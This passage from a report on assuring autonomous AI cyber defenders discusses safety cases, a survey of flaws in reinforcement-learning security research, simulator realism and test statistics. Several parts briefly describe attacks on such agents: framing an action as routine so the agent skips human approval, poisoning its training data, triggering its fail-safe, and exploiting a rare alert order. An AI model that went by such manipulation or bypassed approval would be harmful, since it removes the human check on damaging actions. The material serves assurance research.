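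The guidance is stricter than the PocketAgents trials, where the software blocked connections without human approval. It calls for human review where mistakes could do serious harm, and its examples include system resets and outgoing network traffic. On a live network, a person would probably have to review the restoration of an important server and some of the blocks made in the trials. Approval could easily take longer than the 26 to 76 seconds the agents needed, so an owner who wants that speed would have to show in advance that a particular kind of block is low-risk. The NCSC also asks for this in its September post.

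Under the guidance, the system's designers or operators decide when the agent must seek approval, never the agent itself. An agent that treats an action as routine because an attacker described it that way would not request approval.

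## What evidence would justify relying on such a system

Letting an agent act without approval removes the last check on its mistakes, so its owner needs evidence beforehand that it is safe. Published research supplies less of that evidence than the number of defenders suggests, because many studies omit basic facts about training and most tests are run in simulators.

### Trusted and trustworthy

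A system is trusted if people rely on it. It is trustworthy for a task if it will do that task properly in the conditions it meets. The owners of 8.5 million Windows machines trusted Falcon when a CrowdStrike update crashed their machines. Trust can also grow while the system stays the same. In the drone study, explanations made people agree more often with a detector that was no more accurate than before.

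Assurance is the evidence and argument offered to show that a system is fit for a stated use. It gives people grounds to decide whether the system deserves their trust. The evidence must match the stated use, because evidence that an agent gives analysts good advice doesn't show that it can safely restore servers on its own.

### A safety case for a learned defender

Engineers often justify relying on a system with a safety case, a structured argument that links a claim of safety to the evidence for it. In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) outlined one for agents that keep learning while in use. They discuss accidents in general and do not consider an opponent.

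Bragg and Habli's top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, so somebody has to define "acceptably safe", the system and its environment. Four narrower claims support it. They do not specify what evidence these four claims need, so the table lists evidence that the owner of a network defender could offer.

| Claim | Support from constraints | Support from interpretability | What neither supports |
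| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent is safe as it is now | A shield or fixed check rules out listed actions | A person can check every branch of a small tree | The rules, model and alerts match the real network |
| Learning adds no new hazard | The limits apply whatever the agent learns | A person can compare the old and new trees | Nobody has poisoned the new training data |
| The agent can switch safely to a fail-safe state | Separate software makes the switch at a set limit | An operator can see which condition caused it | The warning comes early enough |
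| The fail-safe state is itself safe | The software blocks disruptive actions in that state | Staff know what the agent will still do | The network can cope without the agent |

The last row is especially difficult in security. A self-driving car can usually pull over, but a network defender that stops acting leaves the intruder free, and one that disconnects everything causes the outage a saboteur wants. An attacker who learns what triggers the fail-safe state can also trigger it. A reasonable compromise is to keep existing blocks in place, take no new disruptive action and call a person, but this works only if somebody is on duty.

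Bragg and Habli recommend watching for leading indicators, which are signs of rising risk that appear before an accident. For a defender, one such sign might be using most of its daily outage budget by mid-morning. They also warn that heavy constraints can reduce safety, because an agent that is never allowed to do anything wrong may not learn which action is safest.

They ask whether an agent could update its own safety case as it learns, an idea they call highly contentious. The idea is a poor fit for security, because an attacker who had manipulated the agent could also corrupt the evidence about it.

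### Eleven faults in 66 papers

McFadden and colleagues studied how well published research would support a case like this. They began with 1,603 papers and kept those that had appeared in leading journals or at leading conferences, or that averaged more than ten citations a year. They then removed papers that didn't apply deep reinforcement learning directly to a security problem, which left 66 published between 2018 and 2025.

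Two reviewers independently rated each of 11 faults, which the study calls pitfalls, as present, partly present or absent in each paper. They agreed on 81.5 per cent of the ratings and settled the rest by discussion, choosing the milder rating when the evidence was ambiguous.

| Fault | Papers with the full fault | Papers with part of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision problem not fully specified | 4 | 35 |
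| Decision problem modelled wrongly | 17 | 6 |
| Hidden information ignored | 20 | 20 |
| Training settings not reported | 21 | 24 |
| Variation between training runs not analysed | 38 | 6 |
| No evidence that training had settled | 28 | 19 |
| Reinforcement learning not justified over simpler methods | 8 | 21 |
| Unclear whether learning caused the improvement | 15 | 18 |
| Test environment too simple | 12 | 15 |
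| Assumptions that real use can't meet | 10 | 9 |
| Changing attackers or networks ignored | 23 | 13 |

Every paper had at least two of these faults. The average was 5.8 per paper when partial and full faults are counted equally, and about three when only the 196 full faults in the table are counted. The most common fault overall was a lack of evidence that training had settled, found in 47 papers, but the most common full fault was ignoring the variation between training runs.

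Some of these are faults of reporting and don't make the defender itself worse. They still weaken assurance much as faults in the defender would, because a buyer who doesn't know the training settings can't tell a sound agent from a lucky one.

The study's selection of papers also limits how far its figures apply. It covered prominent papers, only seven of which dealt with autonomous cyber defence, and left out systems that train several agents together, such as the teams in CAGE 4. Security research using supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples, has similar problems. McFadden and colleagues cite a 2022 review that checked 30 such papers for ten faults and found at least three in each.

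### How much the faults can matter

To show the effects of these faults, McFadden and colleagues trained 20 PPO defenders in MiniCAGE with the default settings and 20 more for each of three variations. Each variation changed only the learning rate (how far each update moves the policy), the discount factor or the clipping limit.

Changing a single setting led to very different performance after 2.5 million steps. By then, scores had levelled off for the default agents and those with a different clipping limit. The other two groups were still improving and varied more from agent to agent, so their scores at that point were a poor guide to how well agents with those settings could perform.

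Single runs would also have been misleading. If the only agent trained with the changed learning rate had scored at the upper end of that group's confidence interval after 500,000 steps, the setting would have looked second best of the four, although the group's average was lower.

In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained two versions of a program that looks for SQL injection, a weakness that lets a visitor slip commands into a website's database. One version practised on sites with and without filters against such commands, and the other only on sites without them. On sites without filters, the versions found 88.5 and 88.7 per cent of the weaknesses respectively. On sites with filters, they found 41.1 and 29.8 per cent. Testing only on the easier, unfiltered sites would have missed the large drop and most of the difference between the versions.

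A third experiment compared trained agents with random choice at disguising records of malicious software so that a detector would pass them. Random edits already worked well, so the list of available edits accounted for much of the success. A network defender needs the same comparison, because powerful actions can make a poor policy look skilful.

The tests of deployment are the most relevant to network defence. In the standard version of CAGE 2, the defender (Blue) moves before the attacker (Red) on every turn. McFadden and colleagues trained defenders with different orders of play and then changed the order.

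| Order in training | Score when Red moves first | Score when Blue moves first | Score in random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Blue first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Random | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

Defenders trained in the standard turn order scored more than four times worse when the attacker, Red, moved first. Real attackers and defenders don't take turns, so a good score in the standard order could depend on a rule that exists only in the simulator. Training with a random turn order helped, but training with Red first worked better, even when the test order was random.

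Training against several attackers, which McFadden and colleagues recommend, also gave mixed results. As reported earlier, adding Meander to the training helped against Meander but hurt against B-line. When the two scripts appeared at random, the defender trained on both averaged −60.2, compared with −61.4 for the B-line specialist, a difference well within the uncertainty. Varying the attackers in training is a sensible precaution, but an owner still has to test whether it worked.

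### From the simulator to a network

Hicks and colleagues give advice on building better simulators, based on a workshop in November 2025 with 25 specialists from universities, companies and government. Four of the researchers also worked on the study of pitfalls, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

The gap between simulation and reality can be divided into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated machines, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap comes from turning a network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. Even a perfect copy of a company's network would close only the virtualisation gap.

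CAGE 2's treatment of time shows why the modelling gap matters. Every action takes one step. If a step represents ten seconds and restoring a server takes half an hour, the restore should last 180 steps, longer than a 100-step episode. Hicks and colleagues recommend giving actions realistic durations and letting attackers, users and defenders act at the same time. They also recommend justifying the episode length, since some intruders hold access to a network for months or years before they attack.

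The agent's observations should also be realistic. Some simulators tell the agent directly that a machine is compromised, which no real monitor can do reliably. Hicks and colleagues call these "magic" observations and point to Cyberwheel, a simulator that builds its observations from existing detection tools. Simulating staff also matters, because otherwise an agent may learn to stop attacks by disrupting everybody's work.

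The workshop also recommended starting with a small version of the problem, comparing it with real software running on virtual machines, and adding complexity gradually. For tests, it recommended training several agents independently and measuring what happens to the network, such as which machines the attacker reaches and how often. Average reward alone shows only how well the agent pursued the reward. This advice is sensible, but it is based on collected experience, and the workshop didn't measure how much each step improves an agent's performance on a real network.

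There is little direct evidence of such a transfer. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory supported a set of simulators with different levels of realism. One aim was to train an agent in a simulator called PrimAITE and move it to PalisAIDE, which runs on virtual machines and real hardware. Hicks and colleagues cite a report that this had "some success" with significant engineering work, but they give no scores. It is therefore unclear how much of its skill the agent kept after the move, and whether it would have kept that skill against an attacker who adapted.

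Language models have been easier to try on real systems. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams from nine public organisations used them to search government code for weaknesses. The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model usage, or about £32 per finding. Some findings were serious, previously unknown weaknesses, while existing safeguards covered others.

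The trial supports using AI for this task, but it doesn't show that an agent can defend a live network. One team had a person check every line of the results, and the models produced possible findings much faster than people could confirm them. A false finding wastes an analyst's time, whereas a needless restore interrupts a service, so an error rate that is acceptable for reporting findings could be far too high for deciding when to restore.

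### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose an agent goes through 300 independent test episodes without breaking a rule. If its true chance of breaking the rule is p per episode, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1 per cent. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean tests. (The slightly higher limits given earlier for robust shields come from two-sided intervals.)

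A limit of 1 per cent is weak for a busy defender, because on a network with ten incidents a day it allows one violation every ten days. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a violation. The tests that are fastest to repeat are usually the least realistic. A fast simulator can easily run 30,000 episodes, but at an hour each on a realistic copy of the network they would take more than three years.

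The same formula applies to training. If five training runs all produce an acceptable agent, the chance that the next run produces a bad one could still be as high as 45 per cent. After 20 good runs the limit is 14 per cent, and after 50 it is 6 per cent. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs and encourage 20 or 50. An owner who installs one agent and never retrains it can concentrate on testing it, but an owner who retrains every month also needs to know how reliable the training is.

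These limits assume that future incidents resemble the tests and that one incident does not affect the next. An attacker who adapts breaks both assumptions. For example, an agent might fail whenever three particular alerts arrive in a certain order, which happens in 0.2 per cent of test episodes. That agent would have a 55 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests. An attacker who discovers the order can produce it in every attack, raising the failure rate from 0.2 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

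Training attackers against the finished agent, as researchers did with KataGo, is more informative than running more episodes against the same scripted attacker, which would make the limit look better without solving this problem. If an attacker succeeds, the agent has a weakness, but if none does, the result shows only that a search of that size found nothing. A test report should therefore state what information the attackers had and how long they were trained.

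A proof that separate software blocks an action covers rare situations as well as common ones. For harm that the owner can't accept even once, such a proof is better evidence than any number of passed tests, provided that its assumptions about the network hold.

### What officials are waiting for

The US Defense Information Systems Agency provides and protects networks for the American military. In June 2026, MeriTalk reported that Brian Hermann, the agency's acquisition executive for cyber, would like to automate 75 to 80 per cent of what a defensive operator does each day. He thinks some defensive decisions can't wait for a person because attackers are using AI.

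Even so, Hermann said the Defense Department was not ready to let AI make such decisions independently at scale. It would first need to be confident that the decisions could be accredited, or formally approved, and that adversaries hadn't hijacked them. He also named poisoning as a major risk, because a poisoned system would respond wrongly to an attack.

He expects a gradual change in which people first review each response rule that an AI system proposes, and later become comfortable letting some rules take effect at once. Comfort is a form of trust, so comfort alone doesn't justify relying on the system. The review period could also produce evidence if the department recorded every proposal, the reviewer's decision and what happened afterwards. That record would be weak evidence if reviewers approved everything within seconds, and several months without incident would reveal little about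 how the system would handle a determined attacker.

Britain's Cyber Shield is more ambitious. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reported in July that automated scanning of British networks already existed in some form, but fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities did not. The NCSC said some of the planned functions would need significant research progress and gave no timeline.

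The plans were more definite by November, when techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* described a five-year programme in which the NCSC provides the core platform and data and companies build the defensive tools. A week earlier, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reported new government money for AI cyber defence.

Cyber Shield's functions include assurance that AI systems used in cyber defence are safe and reliable, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. This fits the NCSC's later call for proof that "low risk" actions really are low risk. Assurance will be harder to provide for many connected agents than for one. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, the agents should be able to learn about threats from one another across organisations. If one organisation's agent wrongly reports a payment company's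 address as malicious, other agents might block that address too, even if every agent passed its own tests.

Michael Jepson of the security firm CybaVerse told Computer Weekly that organisations are mostly failing at basics such as strong passwords and correct configuration. A safety case should also consider this, because if better passwords would prevent most of the intrusions an agent is meant to stop, the agent's remaining benefit may not justify the risk of its mistakes.

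### The European Union's AI Act

The law won't necessarily require owners to collect this evidence. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and protection against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. An autonomous defender's safety case would need much of the same material.

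However, many autonomous defenders would probably fall outside the high-risk category. The category covers safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply, but the Act's introductory text says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. An agent that also controls pumps or circuit breakers would be harder to exclude on that ground. The Act also doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a defender is outside the high-risk category or the Act as a whole, the owner, a customer or another regulator has to demand the evidence.
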